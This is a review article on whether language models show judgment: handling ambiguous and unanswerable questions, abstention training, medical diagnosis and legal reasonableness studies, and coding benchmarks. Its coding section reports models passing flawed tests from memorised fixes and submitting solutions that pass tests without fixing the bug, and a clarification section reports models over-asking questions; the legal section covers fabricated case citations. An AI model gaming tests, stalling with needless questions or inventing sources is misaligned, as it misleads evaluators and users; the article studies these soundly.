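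All ten models were poor at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. Their balanced accuracy was between 51% and 62%, where chance is 50%, so there was little sign that they recognised ambiguity without showing it in their answers. Giving them relevant Wikipedia passages raised the top score only to 67%. The passages made GPT-4o much better at recognising clear questions but worse at recognising ambiguous ones, perhaps because having a source suggested that the question had a single answer. Haiku asked for clarification most often, but slightly more often on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones.

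Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. Tang and colleagues, who used the same collection, found that its annotations were often incomplete, so a question marked as clear may have a second reading that the annotators missed.

The finding that models rarely ask clarifying questions also needs qualifying. The prompt told the models to answer directly, which discourages questions. The grading sorted replies into answers, refusals and clarifying questions, so a reply that named the actress from each *Annie* film would count as an answer, the same as a guess that didn't mention the ambiguity. And the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

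### Noticing a gap and filling it anyway

Mathematics problems with missing information provide better evidence that models can recognize a flaw without acting on it. In an example from Li and Gu (2026), *AbstentionOPSD*, a payphone charges 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, and the problem asks for the price of a 36-minute call without giving the rate for the first 16 minutes. On 404 unanswerable questions, the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B identified the question's flaw during its intermediate steps nearly four times out of five. It still answered in 42.7% of the cases where it had identified the flaw.

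Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found the same pattern even though their prompt told models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" to unsolvable problems. Five reasoning models gave that reply to only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems in one collection. The researchers then interrupted failed attempts partway through and asked for an answer. Of the attempts that had kept repeating themselves until they reached the length limit, more than half produced a correct "I don't know" at some interruption. Repeated interruptions give a model many chances to say this by luck, but a simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could also distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, with more than 80% accuracy in most cases by the end of the reasoning.

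Models point out missing information less often when the question supplies an invented fact that fills the gap. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) took word problems that give no price and asked for a total in dollars. One model replied that the problem contained no financial information when the question added that Jones was born in Ohio, but when the question instead added that Jones sells each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42. Across four small models, the share of replies that pointed out the missing information was 8 to 30 percentage points lower when the added fact was usable than when it was useless.

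Accepting the price may be reasonable, since people in conversation normally go along with what a speaker takes for granted, and a user may be entitled to set the price. The reply would be more worrying if the $3 had come from a faulty search result or another program. Madiraju's experiment didn't tell models to reject facts that were absent from the original problem, so it shows their default behavior, but not whether they could check a source on request.

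### Ambiguity that depends on the model

Tang and colleagues use their count of the correct answers a model can give to decide how it should respond. The model should abstain if it can give none, answer if it can give one, and ask what the user means if it can give several. For the *Jungle Book* question, a model should ask only if it can answer correctly for both films.

A method called CircleClar estimates this number. The model lists every plausible answer and writes a more specific question for each, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film?" for "Scarlett Johansson". It then answers each specific question several times from scratch, and CircleClar keeps the original answer only if the model reliably gives it again. This removes many invented answers, but a false answer still passes if the model gives it consistently.

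Tang and colleagues tested CircleClar and other methods on 100 questions with carefully checked annotations. They scored how well each method's list matched the correct answers the model could give, with 100 for a perfect match. With GPT-5.4-mini, CircleClar scored 74, ten points above the best alternative. With the stronger GPT-5.5, it scored 69, about the same as asking the model once for a list, while another method scored 78. Using CircleClar's count to choose between answering, asking and abstaining generally worked better than letting the model choose. Explaining the rule to the model helped little.

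The rule is based on the number of readings, regardless of how likely each one is, so a model following it would ask which film the user means even when 99 users out of 100 mean the same one.

### Conversations with several turns

A clarifying question doesn't always resolve an ambiguous request, because users can reply vaguely or contradict themselves. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how ten models handle such replies. It started with 1,020 ambiguous requests, each followed by a clarifying question, and used a language model to simulate replies from six types of user: those who answered precisely, were vague, went off topic, contradicted themselves, got facts wrong or refused to explain further. The tested model then had to either ask again or answer. Answering counted as correct for precise and refusing users, and asking again counted as correct for the other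 four types.

| Model | Precise users | Refusing users | Other four types | Average over six types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6 | 72.9 | 44.5 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.8 | 59.8 | 73.6 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 44.4 | 83.6 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.4 | 39.0 | 88.4 | 77.1 |
| o3 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7 | 14.5 | 92.8 | 72.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8 | 35.6 | 94.1 | 74.8 |
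| (A model that always asks) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 66.7 |

The last row gives the score, calculated from the scoring rule, for always asking a question. The best model beat that score by about ten points, and o3 fell below it. Several models in the table asked too many questions, although Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too soon. Claude asked another question of 63% of users who had already given a precise answer, and Gemini kept questioning 85% of those who had declined to say more.

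Luo and colleagues also report that larger models do better. This holds for both pairs of models that share a design, Qwen and Llama, even when the two kinds of correct decision count equally. But two pairs are limited evidence, and the result differs from AbstentionBench's, perhaps because following a confused conversation requires more than spotting a flaw in a single question.

The reported collapse in longer conversations is partly due to the scoring method. Claude's accuracy was 75.1% on the first turn and, in the table above, 74.8% on the second, but its published by-turn score for the second turn is 56.3%. For all ten models, this published score is within one percentage point of the product of the first-turn and second-turn accuracies. This suggests that a conversation counted as correct on the second turn only if the model had also decided correctly on the first. Small models did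 get worse on the third turn, but Gemini and Claude apparently held up well.

Luo and colleagues improved two small models with a procedure called ClarifyAgent, which tracks missing details and guesses the type of user. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 57.9% to 88.0%. The procedure chooses among the same six user types that the researchers used to create the conversations, so it would probably help less with real people.

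### Training a model to abstain

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written instruction made models abstain more often, but instructions can also make performance worse. When Madiraju told one small model to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before replying, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%.

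Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, instead changed the training reward. They first trained a model with 3 billion parameters to imitate good answers and abstentions, then rewarded it as follows:

| Reply | The question has an answer | The question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", and correctly says what is missing | −1 | 1 |
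| "I don't know", but doesn't correctly say what is missing | −1 | 0.3 |

Suppose the model solves 60% of the questions that have answers and can always name what is missing from the others. If u is the probability that a question has no answer, abstaining earns u − (1 − u) on average and answering earns 0.6(1 − u). Abstaining is better when u is above about 62%. Without the penalty of −1 for abstaining on a question that has an answer, the threshold drops to about 38%.

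The experiment matched this prediction. With the penalty, the trained model abstained on 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and correctly explained the problem on 55.1%. The far larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 52.2% and 46.5%. The trained model also wrongly said "I don't know" to 20.4% of answerable questions. Without the penalty, abstention rose to 82.4% on unanswerable questions and to 36.2% on answerable ones.

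Liang and colleagues say that their method preserves performance on answerable questions, since accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. However, a version trained without unanswerable questions reached 67.5%, so learning to abstain reduced the gain by about ten points. The reward also encourages abstention only when a question cannot be answered. On answerable questions, a wrong guess earns more than an admission of ignorance, which is the opposite of what scoring rules for calibrated confidence are meant to encourage.

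Li and Gu changed a model's behaviour with a single unanswerable question, the payphone problem. They gave one copy of Qwen3-4B an extra instruction to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it wasn't. A second copy wrote 32 attempts at the problem without the instruction. At every token, they compared the two copies' probabilities for the next token and adjusted the second copy to be more like the first. They repeated this ten times, then tested the adjusted copy on 744 questions in mathematics, history and science.

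| Version of Qwen3-4B | Handled unanswerable questions correctly | Solved answerable questions | Wrongly abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0 | 90.6 | 0.0 |
| Original with the instruction | 74.8 | 90.3 | 0.6 |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7 | 90.0 | 0.9 |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1 | 87.1 | 3.2 |

Adding the missing rate to the payphone problem removed the benefit, so the example helped only when it lacked needed information. Short examples without mathematics also worked, so the model had probably not just learned to treat payphone problems as suspect.

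Training seems to have changed how the model responded to flawed questions more than how well it detected them. A classifier reading the model's internal activity could separate answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after training. But when the model had identified a flaw while reasoning, it still answered 42.7% of the time before training and 4.5% after. The method needs a model that already responds to the instruction, and Li and Gu tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

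Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. More than half of the test questions were unanswerable. The version trained on the payphone problem scores 39.1 points higher than the original on unanswerable questions and 3.5 points lower on answerable ones. If all errors are equally bad, it does better overall only when at least 8% of questions are unanswerable. For the instruction alone, the threshold is only about 1%, because the score on answerable questions falls by just 0.3 points.

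Other methods also bring small models close to commercial ones. After training with TIAR, Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 57% of the unanswerable mathematics problems, compared with 62% to 68% for the three commercial models. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) adds a sentence to each prompt stating how much an abstention is worth, so the same model could be more cautious for a doctor than for a quiz player.

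### When a guess is better than a question

Each clarifying question takes up some of the user's time, whether or not the model would have guessed correctly. Let p be the probability that the most likely reading is the one the user meant, Q the cost of a question, and C the cost of a wrong guess. Guessing is better when

(1 − p) · C < Q

Suppose a clarifying question takes the user 20 seconds to answer. If the model guesses silently and the user loses ten minutes before discovering a mistake, guessing is better than asking only if the guess is more than about 97% likely to be right. If the model states its assumption, as in "In the 2014 film, Annie was played by…", the user can notice a wrong guess and correct it in perhaps 40 seconds, so guessing is better whenever the guess is more than 50% likely to be right.

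By this reasoning, some benchmarks require models to ask too many clarifying questions. ClarifyMT-Bench treats "Tell me about quantum computing" as a request that needs clarification, since the user hasn't said how much they want to know. A short overview with an offer of more detail would satisfy most people, but a model that gave one would lose marks. When a question has only two or three readings, each with a short answer, a model can cover them all without guessing or asking. A user who refuses to explain further has shown that they would rather get a guess than another question.

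Asking the user to clarify is better when the readings are about equally likely, when an answer takes a long time to produce, when the user is unlikely to notice a wrong assumption, or when the user can't undo a mistake, such as giving a dog the wrong dose. When a question contains a false premise, the model has to point out the error itself, because the user believes the premise and won't see anything to correct.

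In Madiraju's example, the model could have replied that the total is $42 at $3 each, but that the original problem gives no price. A user who meant to set the price would have the answer, and one who got the figure from somewhere else would know to check it.

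## How well do models judge in medicine and law?

Doctors also have to choose between giving an answer and seeking more information, which may require an invasive test such as a biopsy. They get evidence a piece at a time, and each piece changes what is worth finding out next. Two experts with the same evidence may still disagree.

Law adds another difficulty, because some legal standards are deliberately open-ended. A speed limit of 45 miles per hour is a rule that anyone with a speedometer can apply. A grocery store's duty to clean up spills within a reasonable time is a standard. No statute sets the number of minutes, so a court has to decide what was reasonable in the circumstances. A model's score in either field therefore depends heavily on which answers the researchers accepted as right.

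### Diagnosing a simulated patient

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which a single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor lists the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding. Another picks up to three tests that would best tell those diseases apart. A third argues against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it. A fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The panel then agrees to ask a question, order tests or, if it is certain enough, commit to a diagnosis.

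The test uses 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which chooses difficult and instructive cases. The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the whole case file and reveals a finding only when the system requests it. If the system orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. In early trials it had replied "Not Available", which revealed that the request departed from the real doctors' investigation.

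In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything. The patient admitted drinking it, and the panel reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795.

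Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026, together with an announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main figures. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was right on 83% of the difficult cases. Generalist physicians were right on 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

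The panel itself accounts for only part of this lead. The 2025 version of the study compared o3 with and without it:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel, with a spending limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 as a panel, no limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
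| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

(The physicians attempted only the 56 most recent cases.)

A single panel greatly reduced o3's costs but improved its accuracy so little that the gain could be due to chance. Weaker models' accuracy improved more, and the average gain across models was 11 points. According to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), the newer results also depend strongly on the underlying model, and the panel adds little on emergency cases. The savings are still evidence about judgment, because they come from choosing better questions and knowing when to stop. A written procedure can supply some of that judgment, at least for a model that doesn't exercise it unprompted.

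Memorised cases probably don't explain the 2025 scores. Most of the 56 recent cases came out after the models' training data ended, and the systems tended to do better on those than on the rest. Favouritism in the grading is also unlikely, although o3 graded its own panel's diagnoses. A diagnosis counted as correct if it would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged. When physicians graded 112 diagnoses themselves, they disagreed with o3 on five and thought it had been too strict on four of them.

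### What the simulation leaves out

The comparison with physicians is less fair than the comparison between models. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to a specialist, but the study included no specialists and allowed no referrals. Letting physicians look things up cut MAI-DxO's lead on the difficult cases from 61 points to 47, and letting them consult colleagues might cut it further.

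The Gatekeeper also makes the evidence more consistent than it would be in a hospital, because it has access to the diagnosis and the test results it makes up fit the case. Real tests sometimes point to the wrong disease, real patients forget things, and some are too ill to wait for another round of tests.

A bigger gap is that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. Suppose 1 in 100 people with a certain symptom has a serious disease, and a system detects 95% of those cases but also raises an alarm for 10% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, it would detect 95 of the 100 who have the disease and raise false alarms for 990 who don't, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. A test that included only sick patients would measure the 95% detection rate but none of the false alarms. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives. Testing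 abstention only on unanswerable questions has the same flaw.

### How far should new evidence shift an opinion?

A model can reach the right diagnosis without weighing the evidence well. Medical schools use script concordance tests to assess this skill. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, adds one new fact, and asks how far the fact should change the doctor's opinion. The usual scale runs from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

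There is no single right answer. The examiners give the same question to a panel of experts, and an answer earns credit in proportion to how many of them chose it. Suppose a woman has chest pain after a long flight, the possible diagnosis is a blood clot in the lung, and the new fact is a normal oxygen level. With an invented panel of 15 experts, the scoring would be:

| Answer | Experts who chose it | Credit |
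|---|---|---|
| −2, much less likely | 1 | 0.11 |
| −1, somewhat less likely | 9 | 1.00 |
| 0, no change | 4 | 0.44 |
| +1, somewhat more likely | 1 | 0.11 |
| +2, much more likely | 0 | 0.00 |

A model that answers −2 moves in the right direction but too far, and loses nearly all the credit. The experts would average only 73% on this question, so a score well below 100% isn't necessarily poor. A model that always matched the most popular answer would beat nearly everyone on the panel.

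*NEJM AI* published the main study of language models on these tests in 2025. Its 750 questions came from ten international collections, according to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*. Pittman reports in *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* that the models outscored medical students but not residents (doctors in specialist training) or fully qualified attending physicians. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the shortfall to overconfidence.

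The lead researcher, Liam McCoy, told the trade publication ICT&health that advanced models also overrate trivial details and don't change their conclusions when a patient's information changes. Rescaling a model's answers can't fix these errors, because the model has misjudged which facts matter. It might help if models only exaggerated, as it did for the overconfident probabilities of small models after preference training. McCoy added that some training meant to make models more helpful had increased their overconfidence.

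Expert panels have a weakness as a standard, because a model that correctly identified a decisive fact would lose marks if most of the panel had missed it. These results also describe models from 2025 or earlier.

A 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* found a similar weakness using ordinary cases. Rao and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 models on 29 published cases, giving them the information in stages. Medical students scored each stage against the *MSD Manual*, a standard reference work, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest overall score, 78%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 64%. The models did badly at the start, when a doctor has to list the diseases that could explain the symptoms, but well once they had all the information. Succi, one of the researchers,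 told TechTarget that this was "like an open book test as opposed to reasoning through uncertainty". Newer reasoning models did better but were still weak at the early stage, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

These findings are compatible with MAI-DxO's high score. Microsoft's test counts only the final diagnosis, so a system can start with a poor list of possible diagnoses and correct it by ordering more tests. That may partly explain why o3 spent so much when it worked alone. Rao and colleagues also scored the early stages, when models had no later evidence to correct a poor list. They finished testing in December 2025, so their results don't cover this year's strongest models either.

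### Real patients

A study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, on the records of 76 real emergency patients. The model gave a second opinion based on what the staff knew when each patient arrived. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported that it named the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for 67% of the patients, compared with 55% for physicians. That is 51 patients against 42, a difference too small to measure the model's advantage precisely. The model read only text, so it could not see scans or how ill a patient looked. Its opinions were not used to treat anyone.

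The same study shows how much a score depends on the definition of "correct". On 143 difficult journal cases, o1 listed the right diagnosis first 52% of the time and somewhere on its list 78.3% of the time, according to an epocrates summary. If near misses count, the figure is 97.9%. The 52% would matter most to a patient whose doctor acts only on the top suggestion, while the 78.3% would matter more to a specialist looking for other diagnoses to consider.

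In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model improves care by having clinicians use it at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. The clinics gave some clinicians a tool called AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to read the patient's record during the visit and warn of possible mistakes with a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician made every decision. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

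This is better evidence of practical value than a simulation, and it tests a form of verification, since the model had to decide when someone else's plan needed a warning. However, the reviewers saw only the records, so they could have mistaken fuller notes for better care. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered didn't differ clearly between the groups. OpenAI also took part in the study. Finally, the study tested clinicians working with the model, so it doesn't show how well the model would have done alone.

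Microsoft plans a hospital study of MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. EconoTimes reports that the company has given no start date.

### What would a reasonable person say?

Courts often ask what a reasonable person would do. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, reran three published experiments on how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts, using language models as the participants. Like the people in the original negligence study, the models gave more weight to whether others usually took a precaution than to whether it was worth its cost, which law textbooks teach is the main test. They also judged hidden fees in a contract to be more enforceable than fair, as people do. Since the original studies were public,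 some of this agreement could come from the models' training text.

In a broader comparison, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people and 26 models from six companies 25 questions with numerical answers, such as how many weeks late a building project can reasonably be. About half of the people gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal amount. Each model answered each question 20 times, with an instruction not to reason first.

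The models' answers usually fell within the range of the human ones. The two sets of answers differed by more than chance would explain on 23 of the 25 questions, but the difference was very large on only four. The other two questions, about construction delays and how many inappropriate comments a colleague can make before someone should report them, showed no clear difference. The count of 23 may be too high, because the analysis treats 20 answers from one model as though they came from 20 independent respondents.

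Some of the differences matter a lot to the people affected:

| Question | Median human answer | Median model answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before deportation | 10 days | 90 days |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
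| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models tend to favour governments and may favour companies. The evidence about governments is fairly consistent, since the models were more lenient than people on four of the five questions about official powers. The exception was the question about demonstration permits, where the models tended to allow a lower fee. The evidence about companies is more mixed. For example, the models tolerated fewer data breaches at a technology company than people did.

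Knowledge of the law could explain part of the pattern. US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final removal order, which matches the models' median answer. Most models also said that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a home, a figure that appears in many state laws. Recalling a legal time limit isn't obviously wrong, since the question asked what is *legally* reasonable, but it wouldn't tell a court what ordinary people consider reasonable. It would be pattern matching if the model gave the same number whatever the circumstances. The study can't show whether the models would do that, because its questions included almost no circumstances to vary.

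The models also agreed with one another more than people did. Patel and colleagues measured agreement by how far a typical answer was from the median. Of the 22 questions with listed results, the models' answers were closer together than people's on 13 and further apart on five. On the price of a demonstration permit, a typical human answer was $75 from the median, while at least half of the models' answers matched the median exactly. A jury of 12 copies of a model would therefore lose much of the disagreement that makes jurors discuss a case thoroughly. On immigrant detention, though, the models disagreed far more than people did.

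Overall, models from all six companies answered more like men than women, and more like white, older and more educated people than like others. These differences were small, and few showed up on individual questions. The researchers plan to repeat the study with more models and a more diverse group of people, according to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026).

### Giving a model and a judge the same case

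In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) compared GPT-4o with professional judges by reusing an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent should affect such a decision, but on a strict view of the law, sympathy should not.

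GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked. In a 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, they gave GPT-5 a car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. GPT-5 reached the outcome the law called for every time, while the judges did so about half the time.

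GPT-4o did well and the judges did badly by the standard of the altered-problem tests. By that standard, the defendant's likeability, like the size of Oliver's kiwis, shouldn't change the answer. This interpretation has some merit, because people in court are entitled to expect that the outcome won't depend on whether the judge likes them.

The objection is that a judge's work includes noticing when a rule would produce an unjust result, and sympathy may be how judges notice. On this view, a model that always applies the rule lacks a part of judgment that matters most in unusual cases. Neither experiment can settle the dispute. Showing that the judges used good discretion would require evidence that they departed from the law mainly when it led to injustice, and not because they liked a defendant or misread the law.

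The results are some evidence that models can apply law to facts. They also seem to fit the Duke finding that models sometimes treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule. This tendency can help when the law gives a clear answer, but it can be a weakness when the law deliberately leaves the question open. Both experiments used a single invented case with a prepared record, so the model did not have to find the relevant law or decide which witnesses to believe.

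### Invented citations

The best-known failures in law have come from using models to find the relevant law. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of rulings in which a court found that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025.

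These entries show that the problem is widespread and that it continued long after the first cases became famous. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. Five hundred cases would be one in 200 if they had prepared 100,000 filings, but one in 20,000 if they had prepared 10 million. The count also leaves out inventions that no judge or opponent noticed. It can rise even while the models improve, because more people use AI or because courts check more carefully.

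Each case also involves two failures, since the model invented a source and the person who filed it didn't look it up. An invented case is easy to catch because a search of a legal database won't find it, but a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's claim is harder to spot, like the misquoted theorems in the First Proof solutions. A count of invented citations may not include these errors.

### What counts as correct

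The studies compare models with four different standards, and each can mark good judgment as wrong:

| Standard | Where researchers used it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmed diagnosis | MAI-DxO, emergency patients | Whether the decision was sensible at the time |
| The spread of opinion on an expert panel | Script concordance tests | Mistakes that the experts share |
| The answers of ordinary people | *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* | Whether the popular view is lawful or fair |
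| The outcome that the law calls for | *Judge AI*, *Silicon Formalism* | Whether the rule suits the case |

Suppose 100 people go to a clinic with the same mild chest pain, and 95 have heartburn while five are having a heart attack. A model that diagnoses heartburn every time and orders no tests would score 95% against the confirmed diagnoses, but the five people having a heart attack might die. A model that first orders a cheap heart test for everyone shows better judgment, but it would score no higher on the 95 heartburn cases. A panel of cardiologists would probably prefer the model that orders the test.

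If one of the five patients sued, the court would ask whether a reasonably careful doctor would have ordered the test, not just whether the diagnosis was right. It would usually hear from other doctors before deciding.

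## Do models show judgment in software and other paid work?

Software projects also rely on the opinion of experienced colleagues. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, whose code is public, by submitting a "pull request". One of the project's maintainers reads it and either merges it into the code or asks for revisions. Automatic tests usually run first, but the maintainer also has to consider whether other people will be able to understand and modify the code years later.

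*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of working code that a maintainer wouldn't merge. All of a project's warnings were supposed to go through a new function, LOG_WARNING, which sends them to the program's error output. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and wrote the others directly to the error output. Users would still see the right text. But if someone later changed the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line would go to the file, and the rest would still appear on the screen.

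### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

From 2024 to early 2026, developers of coding models commonly reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a bug report or feature request that the project has already resolved. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and its solution has to pass tests it can't see. Some of these tests come from the human fix, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

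OpenAI, which had created SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Most often, the tests required a detail of the human solution that the problem didn't mention. In one case, the tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

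OpenAI chose problems that had given a model trouble, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, it amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

A model could pass some of the flawed tests from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One set of tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't explicitly specify. The model's intermediate steps mentioned that a later version of the software had such a parameter. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for signs of memorisation. All three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks.

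OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks in the benchmark's public version are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that top score came from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests so limited that an incomplete solution can pass, so those points don't prove memorisation.

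### What maintainers reject

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with the opinions of human reviewers. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests in 38% of attempts. METR staff then read 15 of its solutions and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but none of those four included adequate tests of its own, and three lacked proper documentation. METR estimated that fixing these four would take a person an average of 26 minutes each.

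In the larger comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 solutions by five models and 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know which solutions were written by humans and which by models.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human solutions, even though their projects had once accepted all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests.

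The 68% figure shows how much these decisions depend on the reviewer, so a single rejection is weak evidence that a solution is bad. The adjustment assumes that this inconsistency affects human and AI work equally. The models were at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

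The reasons for rejection became less serious as models improved. The number of acceptable solutions barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but more of Opus 4's failures involved only code quality, such as wordy code or ignoring the project's conventions. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. Still, some solutions that passed the tests didn't fix the reported problem or broke other parts of the program.

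METR suggests that better instructions might fix many of the problems, and doesn't claim that models are incapable of meeting maintainers' standards. Training may also have contributed to the problems, because a verifiable reward for passing tests doesn't reinforce clear documentation unless the developer finds a way to reward that too.

### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark based on maintainers' standards. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task turning their standards into a list of criteria. Some criteria are "blocking", meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a solution that didn't meet them. A solution that misses any of these scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

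With invented weights, two solutions to the same bug might score as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the reported bug (blocking) | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Fixes the same bug in a related function (blocking) | 30 | No | Yes |
| Uses clear names | 20 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 0 | 80 |

Both would pass a test that covered only the reported bug.

Some of the criteria concern how well the agent checks its own work. For example, the tests an agent writes must fail on the original, faulty code, because a test that passes before and after the repair can't detect the bug. Other criteria limit which files an agent may change. A language model can adapt the benchmark's tests to the names used in a solution to avoid the "get_annotation" problem.

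Version 2.0, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), puts more weight on requirements that the prompt doesn't state but a careful developer would infer. The second criterion in the table is one of these. The new version also has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Cognition published these scores in October 2026, as percentages:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
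|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 | 26.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At least 49.1% of its solutions must have met every blocking criterion, because no solution can score more than 100%. If those solutions scored 90% on average, the share would be about 55%, so the score may differ from the share of solutions that a maintainer would merge.

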